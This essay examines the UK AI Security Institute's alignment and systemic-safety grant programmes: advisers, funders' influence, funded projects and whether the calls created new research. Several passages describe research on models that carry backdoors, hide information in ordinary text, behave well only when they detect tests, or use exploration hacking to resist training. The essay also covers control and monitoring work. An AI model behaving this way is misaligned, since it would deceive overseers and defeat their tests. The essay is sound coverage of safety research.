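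Canada's national call adopted AISI's priorities. CIFAR's *Fonds d’alignement Demande de propositions* repeats, in French, AISI's explanations, its sample questions and its apology for covering some subjects in more detail than others.

The advisory board had a better opportunity to influence the agenda. It has seven members:

- Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning researcher at the Université de Montréal
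- Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at Berkeley
- Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon
- Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University
- Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind
- Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist at New York University
- Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research

The UK AI Security Institute says on its website for the project that the advisers guide the project's "direction and research focus". In February 2026, the government went further and described the board as leading the project. Neither explained what the board could decide. Its members may have approved the list of areas, commented on a draft or had little involvement beyond being named as advisers.

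Several advisers' work appears in the agenda. One group of questions concerns backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model behave differently when it receives a particular input. AISI recommended starting with a 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues and listed two later papers she co-wrote. In its complexity questions, AISI asked whether the results on debate have counterparts in an approach that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. It also referred applicants to Redwood's list of project ideas. The advisers may have asked for these references, but AISI may equally have recruited people whose work it already valued. The second explanation seems more likely for Goldwasser, because few people have worked on the theory of undetectable backdoors and any reading list on the subject would probably include the 2022 paper.

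### Whether the partners chose the projects

AISI told applicants that each funder could score proposals "according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. A partner could therefore have favoured projects that suited it, at least when allocating its own money.

OpenAI says its grant neither created a new selection process nor influenced the existing one, and that the money funded more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted. This is plausible because full applications were due by 15 October 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant four months later. At the mean grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects, which could have been the next 12 on AISI's ranking. But OpenAI could also have picked 12 it liked from the vetted proposals. Outsiders cannot check because, except for the four Canadian awards, the partners have not published who paid for which project.

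The clearest potential conflict of interest involves Bengio, an adviser to the fund who founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. AISI put LawZero's project first among the three it highlighted. AISI had promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of selection, and its account of the process does not give the advisory board a role in choosing projects. There is no sign that Bengio had a say in the award, but reviewers would have known that LawZero's founder was advising the fund. AISI could remove much of the doubt by publishing the names of the selection board and of anyone who recused themselves from a decision.

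Transformer pointed out at the launch that Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. OpenAI later became the fund's largest known outside contributor, but Kolter's position is less awkward than this suggests because he had joined the advisory board at least seven months earlier.

### AI companies paying for research on their own products

An AI company benefits if researchers conclude that its models are safe, or that developers can make future ones safe without slowing down. It can encourage such conclusions without falsifying anything, by supporting research on questions it finds convenient. Researchers who hope for another grant or need its computing credits may also avoid work that would embarrass it. Drug trials paid for by manufacturers reach favourable conclusions more often than independent trials do, which gives some reason for concern about AI research.

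AISI told Alignment Project applicants that limits on publication would depend on the funding source and the type of project, and advised them to check with the funder before sharing results. It expected extra restrictions mainly with venture capital funding. Grant holders own what they invent, but they must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others, which could let an AI company use the results without paying. Such use is partly the aim of alignment research, because a safety method does no good until developers adopt it.

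OpenAI justifies outside funding by arguing that AI companies are not the best place for every kind of alignment research. These companies have the most advanced models and the computing power to experiment on them. But OpenAI also wants people to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that don't fit any company's plans, partly because today's main methods might not work on later systems. If every company relied on similar techniques and those failed, nobody would have an alternative ready. The argument is reasonable, but a company could accept it and still prefer some outside ideas to others.

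The comparison with drug trials is weak for much of this portfolio, because a theorem about debate or a model of incentives doesn't evaluate a sponsor's product as a trial does. Other researchers can also check a proof without the sponsor's help. The worry is more serious for projects that test existing models, such as the one in Tübingen on whether models behave better when they detect a test. Its results could embarrass any of the companies in the coalition. The institute names the UK government as its funder and plans to release its results openly, which should protect the researchers' independence even if the government is passing on some of the partners' money.

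Government leadership is only a partial safeguard, however, because ministers share some of the companies' aims. When the UK government launched the fund, it named "trust" as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and argued that solving alignment would remove that barrier. A finding that nobody could yet make advanced systems trustworthy would be unwelcome to both ministers and OpenAI.

### The winners

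AISI has published a full list of the winners. The table below covers eleven projects that AISI, CIFAR or the winners' institutions have described, including the four Canadian ones. It matches each project to the closest AISI research area, based on the project's title and description.

| Project | Leads | Nearest area | Leads' field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Probabilistic methods | AI safety |
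| Mechanism and information design | Bergemann, Morris | Economic theory and game theory | Economics |
| Designing human-AI interactions | Smolin, Dworczak | Economic theory and game theory | Economics |
| Precision optimisation | Silverstein, Ganguli | Learning theory | Physics |
| A mathematical model of misalignment | Van Roy | Learning theory | Engineering |
| (Mis)aligned preferences | Duchi, Van Roy, Johari | Post-training | Statistics and engineering |
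| Test awareness | Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko, Geiping | Benchmark design and evaluation | AI safety |
| Game-theoretic guarantees (Canada) | Jin | Economic theory and game theory | Computer science |
| Fine-tuning against resistant behaviours (Canada) | Kong | Post-training | Statistics |
| Simulated physics data (Canada) | Kahn | Learning theory | Physics |
| Rare event risks (Canada) | Jiang | Probabilistic methods | Statistics |

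The eleven projects in the table cannot show how all the awards divide among the research areas. None is mainly about complexity theory, cryptography or cognitive science, although AISI and OpenAI both describe a wider range of subjects than the table contains. Universities also tend to publicise awards to well-known professors, and AISI picked its three highlights to show the portfolio's variety.

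### Scientist AI

LawZero is trying to build an AI system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and part of the project concerns the text the system learns from. A language model normally learns to predict the next word of a web page, whoever wrote it. If thousands of forum posts repeat a false rumour, the model does better in training if it repeats the rumour too. LawZero's "contextualization" system would track where each statement came from and how reliable the source is. The model could then learn that certain people spread the rumour, and treat whether it is true as a separate question. It could also learn from a threatening message that someone made a threat, without learning to make threats.

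The other part splits the reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning as little tendency to pursue an outcome, because a system without goals has no reason to deceive anyone.

This makes the system easier to supervise only if the two components exchange no information beyond what the words mean. Models might learn to hide information in normal-looking text, and AISI asks in its agenda whether theory can set useful limits on how much they could hide. LawZero's design therefore depends partly on a question that AISI was asking other applicants to answer.

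### Mechanism and information design

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. In one part of the project, they want to model the trade-offs in systems that adapt to their users over time. An assistant that learns a user's tastes, for example, becomes more helpful but may also get better at telling the user what they want to hear.

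The other strand is "memory design". A developer can decide what an AI system remembers, which an employer can't do with a worker. Suppose a developer gives a model the same task 100 times. The first 99 are tests in which the developer would catch any misbehaviour, and the last is real. A model that remembers how many tasks it has done can behave well in the tests and misbehave on the last task. If the developer wipes the model's memory after each task and the model can't tell the tests from the real task, misbehaving on any task carries a 99% chance of being caught. Misbehaving is then worthwhile only if the gain is more than 99 times the penalty.

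This is a new problem for economists as well as AI researchers, because existing theory mostly deals with people, whose memories nobody else controls. The example also shows that if the model can detect a difference between the tests and the real task, it can tell when misbehaviour is safe even without a memory.

### Predictable optimisers

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training to reduce its errors. An ordinary optimiser behaves roughly like a ball rolling with friction through a hilly landscape, where height represents the size of the model's errors. The ball eventually settles in a valley, but a large model has many valleys of about the same depth, and nobody can predict which one the ball will end up in. Depending on the valley, the resulting model might tell the truth or say whatever its reviewers will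 believe.

Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball has no friction, so it never loses energy and keeps moving. Physicists can calculate how likely it is to be in each part of the landscape. In principle, a developer who knew that training had a 30% chance of producing the truthful model could adjust the set-up to raise that chance.

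There are two obstacles to making a model safer this way. The calculation assumes that the ball has had time to explore the landscape, but a real training run may cover only a tiny part of it. Researchers would also need to know which valleys contain truthful models, and they can't learn that from the theory of the optimiser. The team plans to test the method at a meaningful scale and find out whether developers can use its predictability in practice to control training, for example by steering it towards an aligned solution when a misaligned one is simpler. It will also test whether a change to the model's attention blocks, the parts that relate words to one another, speeds up training.

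### Tests that models recognise and failures too rare to find

The Tübingen project deals with the weakness in the memory example. If a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will see it misbehave in only 0.5% of tests, a tenth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would make them more confident in this incorrect estimate.

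Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping plan to build tools for measuring and reducing this effect. They include probes, which look for signs in a model's internal activity that it has detected a test, and steering methods, which change that activity while the model runs. A tester could try to suppress those signs and see whether the model behaves worse. The team will also share recipes for training "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it.

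Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is studying failures that are too rare to show up in ordinary tests. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. Showing that it fails less than once in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Jiang proposes to use statistical methods designed for rare events, which Brooks describes as standard tools that researchers seldom apply to language models. Several other projects in the table also apply established methods to a new subject.

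Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, wants to know whether developers can rely on further training to correct a model that goes wrong after release, or whether they need more fundamental safeguards. Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto is looking for provable guarantees when several AI agents work together. Yali Du's systemic safety grant covers a similar subject, which suggests that AISI's two headings overlap.

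Yonatan Kahn's project is less directly related to safety. Kahn, also at Toronto, will train models on simulated particle physics data, because researchers who generate the data know exactly what a model should learn from it. This could help explain how models generalise, a question raised on AISI's learning theory page, but most machine learning theorists would want to know that whether or not they cared about alignment.

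Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects. Ben Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi leads the other project, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, on what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

### How many of the leads were new to alignment

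Some of these eleven projects seem to have brought in the newcomers AISI wanted. The four economists are the most likely examples. Bergemann and Morris hold named chairs at Yale and MIT. Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak work in economics at Toulouse and Northwestern, and the Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announced their award. Confirming that the four were newcomers would require checking their earlier publications.

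Other winners were already in the field. LawZero exists to work on AI safety, and all three leads in Tübingen were running safety research groups when they won. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Ganguli, a Stanford physicist, among the people who shared $16.6 million of alignment funding in April 2022. Silverstein may be new to alignment, but had already helped to develop the optimiser that the project will test.

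AISI's rules favoured established researchers, even those moving into alignment from fields such as economics, over people starting their careers. Applicants had to list earlier work relevant to their proposal, and AISI warned that those who could not show they had delivered research were less likely to succeed. PhD students could not lead a project unless their university employed them. The grants could pay for PhD students who worked on a project, but not for a full four-year doctorate. They also could not pay for training, because AISI expected teams to have the skills they needed.

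No published results from the eleven projects have been found so far. That is much weaker evidence of failure than the similar gap for the systemic grants, because those were meant to last only a year. AISI named the Alignment Project's winners in February 2026, and projects can run for up to two years. The Tübingen team, for instance, may not finish until early 2028.

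## The argument that the calls repackaged existing agendas

A critic who thinks AISI mostly renamed existing research could argue from three premises:

1. The content of the calls existed before AISI published them.
2. The people who wrote the lists of questions were already working on those questions.
3. The money went largely to researchers who were already doing such work.

The critic would conclude that the calls only renamed existing research. The two calls should be judged separately, because AISI took the ideas for the systemic call mainly from other people, while much of the alignment agenda came from its own staff and their collaborators.

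### The eight works behind the systemic call

Nearly every element of AISI's definition of systemic AI safety had appeared in earlier work, and AISI acknowledged this. In its October 2024 call, it cited eight publications, all from 2022 to 2024.

Roel Dobbe had already stated the central idea in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Dobbe argued that technical choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, because safety also depends on where people use the system, whom it affects and which institutions surround it. AISI cited Dobbe and a 2023 paper by Heidy Khlaaf on assessing the risks of AI-based systems when it called for a more holistic approach to safety.

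AISI's contrast between testing a model and studying its surroundings also had a precedent. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposed evaluating AI in three layers: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects wider systems such as the economy ("systemic impact"). AISI's staff had worked mostly on the first layer, and the grants were largely for the other two. AISI also cited two 2024 publications on sociotechnical approaches, one by Bogen and Winecoff and a research agenda by Curtis and colleagues.

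Bernardi and colleagues' *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) came closest to the call's rule against changing models. They argued that a dangerous capability becomes harder to keep out of circulation as more developers learn to build it, so society should also reduce the harm it does once it has spread. They divided the measures for doing this into avoiding, defending against and remedying harmful uses. For fraud with cloned voices, for example, criminal penalties might deter some fraudsters, banks could stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and victims could get their money back, all without anyone altering a model.

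AISI cited the other two works for narrower points. It used a 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues on increasingly agentic systems to support its interest in how AI agents might interact. It cited a 2023 article by Aviv Ovadya on "violet teaming" for the idea of using advanced AI defensively. In violet teaming, testers look for ways a model could harm an institution and then use the same model to help build a defence.

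The first premise therefore holds for the ideas in the systemic call. But the eight works were recent and came from several communities, and most offered frameworks or arguments rather than studies of particular sectors. Weidinger and colleagues advised evaluators to look at effects on the wider economy, but researchers still had to find out, for example, how much a hospital relies on a chatbot. AISI's lists of sectors and example projects brought the frameworks closer to research that someone could do in a year. This contribution was useful but modest, given that the scheme had promised to found a field.

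The second premise is much weaker for this call, in which AISI promoted other people's ideas more than its own. AISI's staff mostly tested models, and neither of the programme's two leaders, Summerfield and Avin, was the lead author of any of the eight works. Some of the authors AISI cited may still have helped to write the call, since it thanked several outside researchers for contributions and advice without naming them.

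### The alignment agenda beside three other lists

AISI referred Alignment Project applicants to lists from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists problems that the company's alignment researchers would like others to work on.

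A third list comes from the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for research in 21 areas. The request closed to most applicants in April 2025, more than three months before AISI opened the Alignment Project.

The table gives the nearest counterpart to each of AISI's areas. It matches the problems, even where the lists suggest different methods.

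| AISI's area | Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information theory and cryptography | None | Whether written reasoning is faithful | Encoded reasoning; backdoors |
| Computational complexity theory | Amplified oversight | Scalable oversight | Debate, within control evaluations |
| Economic theory and game theory | None | Governance of groups of AI agents | None |
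| Probabilistic methods | Uncertainty | None | Estimating rare misbehaviour |
| Learning theory | Robust training | Generalising from weak or easy supervision | Inductive biases |
| Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning | Limited optimisation | Exploitable errors in oversight | Reward hacking of human oversight |
| Cognitive science | Human bias, within amplified oversight | Exploitable errors in oversight | Reward hacking of human oversight |
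| Interpretability | Interpretability | Understanding model cognition | Seven areas on model transparency |
| Benchmark design and evaluation | Alignment stress tests | Evaluating capabilities and alignment | Interpretability benchmarks; tests for hidden dangerous behaviour |
| Post-training and elicitation | Guiding model behaviour; capability elicitation | Unlearning | Alternatives to adversarial training; unlearning |
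| Monitoring and red teaming | Monitoring; control evaluations | AI control | Control evaluations; activation monitoring |

Every AISI area has a counterpart on at least one of the other lists. The matches are closest in the last four rows, where AISI's headings are specialisms within machine learning or AI safety. In the upper rows, the other lists often include the same problem but not the discipline AISI wanted to apply to it.

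Anthropic, Shah and colleagues, and AISI all address errors in human judgement, but only AISI made them a subject for psychologists, for instance by asking whether raters do better if they discuss an answer first. Anthropic compares an advanced model to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and learns to write answers that get high marks even when the student knows they are wrong. It proposes a technical remedy, in which researchers would recreate the situation artificially and look for a better training signal. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling people's biases and correcting for them.

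### Questions that AISI inherited

The idea of asking psychologists also predated AISI's call. UK AISI wrote that its first group of questions for cognitive scientists was inspired by a 2019 paper by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Irving and Askell had suggested testing debate with people in place of AI systems, and AISI asked for such tests again six years later, when Irving was its chief scientist.

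The closest match with another funder is in probabilistic methods. Wu and Hilton had posed the problem of estimating how often a model does something so rare that ordinary testing would miss it. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to its 21 areas, quoted their definition of the problem and asked for new methods that would do better on their benchmarks. UK AISI then quoted the same definition and asked for new methods for the same benchmarks. It also asked whether such work could help researchers find the situations in which a model would behave badly.

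The rest of that page also restates existing programmes. One part covers Scientist AI, the approach of Yoshua Bengio, who advises the fund. The other covers translating informal arguments into formal logic, partly to extend the reach of Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the fund's partner ARIA. A researcher who already followed those three programmes would have found little new on the page.

Economics has the strongest case for being new, because the other lists have nothing like AISI's question about the safest contract for a worker who might sabotage the employer. Anthropic's nearest topic is groups of AI agents that coordinate badly even if each one is aligned. Google DeepMind left such harms out of its plan on the grounds that they often require new norms or institutions. AISI's question is about a single developer and a single system with its own aims. But AISI recommends a 2018 paper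 by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield that already described alignment as a problem of incomplete contracts, meaning contracts that can't specify what to do in every situation. The general comparison was therefore seven years old, although AISI's particular question may have been new.

AISI labelled some questions as having no earlier work that it knew of. In several cases it can only have meant that nobody had answered the question, so the label doesn't answer the critic as directly as it seems to. On the cognitive science page, for example, AISI gave the label to only one question, a request for experiments with people on how small changes affect methods such as debate. AISI's alignment team had asked for the same experiments about two months earlier.

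Another example is traps, mistakes that a learner can't undo. Many theories of learning assume that an agent can try something, see that it fails and do better next time. That doesn't work if one wrong guess at a password locks the account for good. One question UK AISI lists as new is whether an algorithm could keep a guarantee of good performance in a world with traps, even if its assumptions about that world are wrong. Yet it credits a 2023 work by Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of ideal agents, for the kind of guarantee it wants.

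Some questions with the label do seem to be new. AISI wants a theory of behaviours that appear only when developers mix two kinds of training data. It also asks whether investigators could catch a lying model more reliably by interrogating it while measuring its internal activity. An interrogator can press the model on a particular claim, and the measurements might work even if the model lies convincingly. Researchers had studied the two techniques separately, and AISI proposed combining them.

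So the first premise holds for most of the alignment agenda, with exceptions in economics, learning theory and interpretability. Nobody has checked the questions one by one against earlier literature, so the share that are exceptions is unknown.

### The alignment team's agenda of May 2025

The second premise is strongest for the questions about debate. In May 2025, less than three months before the Alignment Project opened, AISI's alignment team published a research agenda with seven theoretical problems from its work on debate. All seven reappear on the complexity theory page of the call, some in almost the same words. For example, AISI points out in both places that a debater with a correct answer has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which part of the argument to pursue, and asks whether researchers could relax this requirement.

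One of the problems on the May list came from earlier work outside AISI. In 2024, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as a game in which a defender tries to recognise the input that triggers one. They left open whether there is a natural class of models for which this is easy even though learning such a model from examples is hard. After including the problem in the May list, AISI put it on two pages of the call, one under complexity theory and one under cryptography, so counting the questions in the call would overestimate the number of separate problems.

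Other parts of the agenda also came from specialists. Stastny, Korbak and colleagues (2025) wrote the list of control problems, *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)*. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another of the fund's advisers, was one of the five writers. The learning theory list, which UK AISI published under Edmund Lau's name, twice cites a 2024 paper by Lau and colleagues on measuring the complexity of what a network has learned. It also includes a question about whether such measurements could predict changes in a model's honesty.

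Some of the same people also contributed to the other lists. Jonah Brown-Cohen, the first author of the debate paper on which AISI based much of its complexity page, was a core contributor to Google DeepMind's plan, where AISI advised applicants to look for other ideas.

The Alignment Project openly traced its emphasis on debate to past work by AISI's teams. But the May agenda doesn't account for everything in the call. The call covered contracts, for example, which weren't among the problems the alignment team had listed, although the team had said it wanted to hear from game theorists.

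The second premise is therefore largely true of the alignment agenda, but it gives the critic little support, because it is also true of most such lists. Open Philanthropy wrote that its areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Anthropic asked its alignment researchers to describe problems they considered important, then sorted the answers into categories. This reliance on insiders is hard to avoid, because someone who has never worked on debate is unlikely to know which of its theorems has a weak assumption. The main drawback is that insiders may overlook other approaches, which is a reason to expect a narrow agenda rather than an empty one.

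### Whether the community underrated these areas

AISI defended its choice of areas by saying that AI safety researchers "currently underrate" them. The other lists support this claim for theoretical work. Shah and colleagues wrote that some approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. They thought it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030, so they prioritised measures that a company could quickly add to its existing methods. They recommended formal methods, the science of deep learning and agent foundations (the theory of how an ideal agent should reason and act) as longer-term bets, but put all three outside their main focus.

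Open Philanthropy had a similar preference. Only two of its 21 areas, estimating rare misbehaviour and the theory of inductive biases, came under the heading "trust from first principles". In its guide, it said that it was more sensible, wherever possible, to study today's models by running thorough experiments than by "doing math or theorizing". It accepted that experiments can't settle some questions, such as whether any input at all would make a model misbehave, and expected theory to become more important as models improved.

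When the fund opened, at least one outside reader called AISI's agenda "surprisingly theoretical", giving information theory, game theory and cognitive science as examples. This was a passing remark in a short online post, but it suggests that not everyone saw the agenda as the usual list of topics.

AISI's defence doesn't work for the whole agenda. Control evaluations were among the topics Open Philanthropy was most eager to fund, and a third of its 21 areas were about making models more transparent. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave interpretability and control their own headings. Researchers seem unlikely to have been underrating either subject in 2025, unless AISI meant particular questions within them.

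Even where AISI was right, its defence doesn't contradict the first premise, because a problem that few people work on can still be an old one. AISI could fairly claim to have moved money towards neglected questions, but that wouldn't show it thought of them.

### Restating a problem as new work

A better reply to the critic is that turning a vague worry into a precise question for another discipline is itself research. In May, the alignment team planned to do this by breaking down existing alignment proposals, finding the gaps and expressing as many of them as possible as well-defined problems within established fields. It would then look for experts outside alignment and pay them to solve those problems.

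The treatment of human error shows how much a problem can change when it is restated for complexity theorists. The original worry, that judges may share the same mistakes, is hard for them to work with. The team's version assumes that people answer some small fraction of questions wrongly, without assuming anything about which ones. If errors on that scale could reverse the result, the debate should report that the result is uncertain.

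Suppose a conclusion depends on the majority of 100 small judgements, and people may be wrong about up to five of them. If the judgements favour the conclusion by 60 to 40, correcting five errors would still leave a majority of 55 to 45, so the conclusion stands. If they favour it by 52 to 48, the true result could be 47 to 53, so the outcome of the debate should be reported as uncertain. The team still has to make the large assumption that people are wrong no more often than the chosen limit. But a theorist can now try to design a debate that meets the requirement or prove that no such debate exists.

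One commenter on UK AISI's May agenda made roughly this case. The commenter did not expect debate to work, but was glad that the team had used it to find smaller problems that would be useful to solve anyway. The commenter also saw a limit to the approach, because a notion such as systematic human error may be as hard to define as alignment itself. Researchers might then have to develop the notion gradually, or get it from another learned process, instead of defining it first.

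A member of the team agreed that some of the ideas should be useful even without debate. Breaking down the proposal had also led the team to suspect that exploration hacking was a larger part of the alignment problem than it had thought. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain answers during training so that the training can't reinforce them. This change in what the team considered important suggests that the exercise did more than rename an old proposal.

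Three complexity theorists later found an error in the debate paper's definition of a stable argument. This also suggests that the formal version of the problem was more than a new name for an old idea, since a new name could not contain an error of that kind. It is unclear whether the call had anything to do with the theorists' work.

This reply is weaker where AISI left the restating to applicants. On its economics page, AISI often names a well-known model, such as one of persuasion between a sender and a receiver, and asks what the model implies for AI. An economist would still have to specify the AI system's objectives, what information it has and what the developer can observe. If that work is original, the economist and the grant deserve most of the credit, and the list of questions deserves a smaller share.

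### Where the money went

There is little evidence on the third premise. Information is available for only three of the 20 systemic projects, and in all three the researchers were continuing earlier work. Of the eleven Alignment Project awards described earlier, two went to established AI safety groups and two to economists who were probably newcomers. This evidence doesn't support the word "largely" for either call.

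Two of the alignment awards fit the critic's account well, since the question, the earlier work and the grant all involve the same people. On the interpretability page of its agenda, AISI asked whether researchers could detect and prevent models' awareness of being tested, and cited a 2025 paper by Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues. Abdelnabi co-leads the Tübingen project, which won a grant to study that problem. AISI also described Scientist AI in the agenda and then funded Bengio's LawZero to work on it.

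Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris's grant is a weaker example of repackaging. UK AISI cited their 2005 work on robust mechanism design and their 2019 work on information design, and they later won a grant for a project on mechanism and information design. But AISI cited these works as economic tools that someone might apply to alignment, and the grant was for using tools they had spent years developing on a different subject. A critic could say the project continues their earlier work, but so does almost any project in which an expert applies a method to a new problem.

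### From the premises to the conclusion

Even if all three premises were true, the critic's conclusion wouldn't follow. The first two are about where the questions came from, but the conclusion is about whether the calls created research. A funder can create research without asking new questions, by paying more people to work on old ones or by funding work that the same people could not otherwise afford.

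AISI's alignment team had more or less conceded the first premise in advance. It wrote in May that existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment, and it saw a shortage of people rather than questions. The critic is therefore right that most of the questions came from existing agendas, but AISI was relying on good questions already being available.

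The systemic call is more open to the criticism because AISI had said it wanted to found a field and learn which problems mattered. Borrowed ideas were a reasonable starting point, but AISI needed the grant holders to produce something that Dobbe, Weidinger and Bernardi had not already proposed, such as measurements from a particular sector or a remedy tested there.

For both calls, the critic would need to show what the researchers would have done without the money. The complexity theorist AISI hoped to attract might have spent the year on cryptography instead, in which case the grant created alignment research even if the question came from a 2018 paper. The Tübingen group would probably have kept studying test awareness in some form, so its grant may mainly have paid for a larger team and faster progress.

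## The argument that the calls established recognised categories

AISI's calls could have established recognised categories even if most of the questions were old. Fields often form around old questions once enough people agree on what to call them and on where to publish, hire and apply for money. Showing that the calls had this effect requires evidence that people outside AISI adopted its labels, that the labels stayed in use after the grants ended, and that neither would have happened without the calls.

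A research subject can grow even if its label doesn't catch on. Researchers may study AI's effects on hospitals for the next thirty years without ever calling the work systemic AI safety. The label still matters because a shared name helps an economist and an engineer with related projects find each other, and AISI had hoped its grants would bring such people together.

### AISI's own change of label

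AISI moved away from the term "systemic AI safety" very early. On 5 March 2025, four weeks before it announced the winners of the systemic grants, it opened the Challenge Fund with "societal resilience" as the heading for AI's effects on society. The announcement of the winners was also titled *Strengthening AI resilience*.

AISI does not appear to have explained the change. It had just replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own name, so a heading that ended in "safety" may have looked dated. Lawyers and financial regulators also used "systemic" in other senses. The new word wasn't a big departure, since C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, a Cambridge data science centre's notice about the 2024 grants, had already described their purpose as making the world "more resilient to AI-related risks".

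AISI also set up Societal Resilience Team. UK AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* gives the team four priorities:

- critical overreliance, such as depending on AI to run an energy grid
- emotional dependence on AI companions and similar systems
- fraud and other crime
- instability in the financial system, as AI agents make more connected decisions

The 2024 call covered over-reliance and financial instability. Emotional dependence looks like a newer interest since, judging by their titles, none of the twenty systemic projects is about it.

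The team chose these priorities using criteria that the 2024 call lacked. A risk must come from current or near-term AI, be capable of causing serious harm, and be one the team believes it can track and reduce. A study of classroom teaching could easily have qualified as systemic AI safety, but under the newer criteria its author would have to identify a serious harm. So AISI kept the subject but defined it more narrowly and stopped calling it systemic AI safety.

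The twenty projects probably had little to do with this improvement. *Navigating the uncharted* invites applications to the Challenge Fund, which closed on 1 August 2025. By then the projects had been running for six months at most.

Outside AISI, the newer wording has been used more widely than the old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the 2026 Singapore Consensus both discuss making society more resilient to AI, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* refers to AISI's work by its later name. It is hard to credit AISI with much even here, because planners for floods and power cuts have used the word "resilience" for decades. No call from another funder under the heading "systemic AI safety" has turned up.

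A permanent team in a government institute is still a kind of recognition. Rip and Voß argued that an umbrella term becomes established when programmes and careers come to depend on it, and some careers at AISI now depend on "societal resilience". The 2024 call may have helped make that team possible by treating AI's effects on society as a safety problem. But AISI renamed the programme within a year, so it can't expect outsiders to keep using the old name.

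### The missing second phase

AISI intended the twenty grants as a first phase. *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, its October 2024 call, set out goals for "phase one", and Computer Weekly reported that more money would follow as AISI launched further phases. The first phase was allotted £4 million of the £8.5 million earmarked, leaving £4.5 million.

No official announcement of a second phase has turned up, nor any official account of what happened to the £4.5 million. The AI Security Institute's grants page mentions only the first twenty projects, but it is too old to rule out a later decision. However, a new round of grants would have needed a public call, which would have been hard to miss.

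The money may have gone into the Challenge Fund, which opened five months after the systemic call and was worth a similar amount, £5 million. This is a guess, as no document found so far connects the two. Even if the money did go there, research on society lost funding. If AISI had divided the Challenge Fund equally among its four priorities, societal resilience would have received £1.25 million, little more than a quarter of the £4.5 million.

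The gap matters more for this scheme than for most because its first grants were suited mainly to pilot studies. A team that had spent the year measuring how doctors use a chatbot would have needed the larger second-phase grant to test a remedy. When its money ran out in early or mid-2026, the team had to find another funder interested in the same question, probably under a different name.

A shortage of money is no longer a good explanation for the lack of a second phase. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, more than 26 times the missing sum, in the package set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the package in terms of cyber-attacks, biological threats and the testing of powerful models. It does not mention research grants, though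 AISI could still spend some of the money on them.

AISI's recruitment that month followed a similar pattern. *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed eight posts, in teams that included alignment, chemical and biological risks, and "human influence", but none in a team named after systemic safety or societal resilience. Eight vacancies are a small sample, and a team with no vacancies may be fully staffed.

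### New money for groups of AI agents

One part of systemic AI safety did attract new funding. On 11 June 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that studies cooperation among AI systems, announced up to $10 million for research on what happens when many AI agents interact. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supported the call. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant, $10 million is about £7.5 million, nearly twice what AISI spent on all twenty systemic projects.

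Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes four priorities, and most of them resemble something in AISI's 2024 call:

- The funders want realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces. AISI had suggested simulating failures in finance.
- They want a science of agent networks that explains how groups become volatile or develop abilities that no single agent has. Yali Du's systemic grant was for research close to this.
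- They want researchers to stress-test the systems that give agents identities and reputations. AISI had asked for identifiers and activity logs.
- They want ways to monitor large populations of agents and limit the harm they do.

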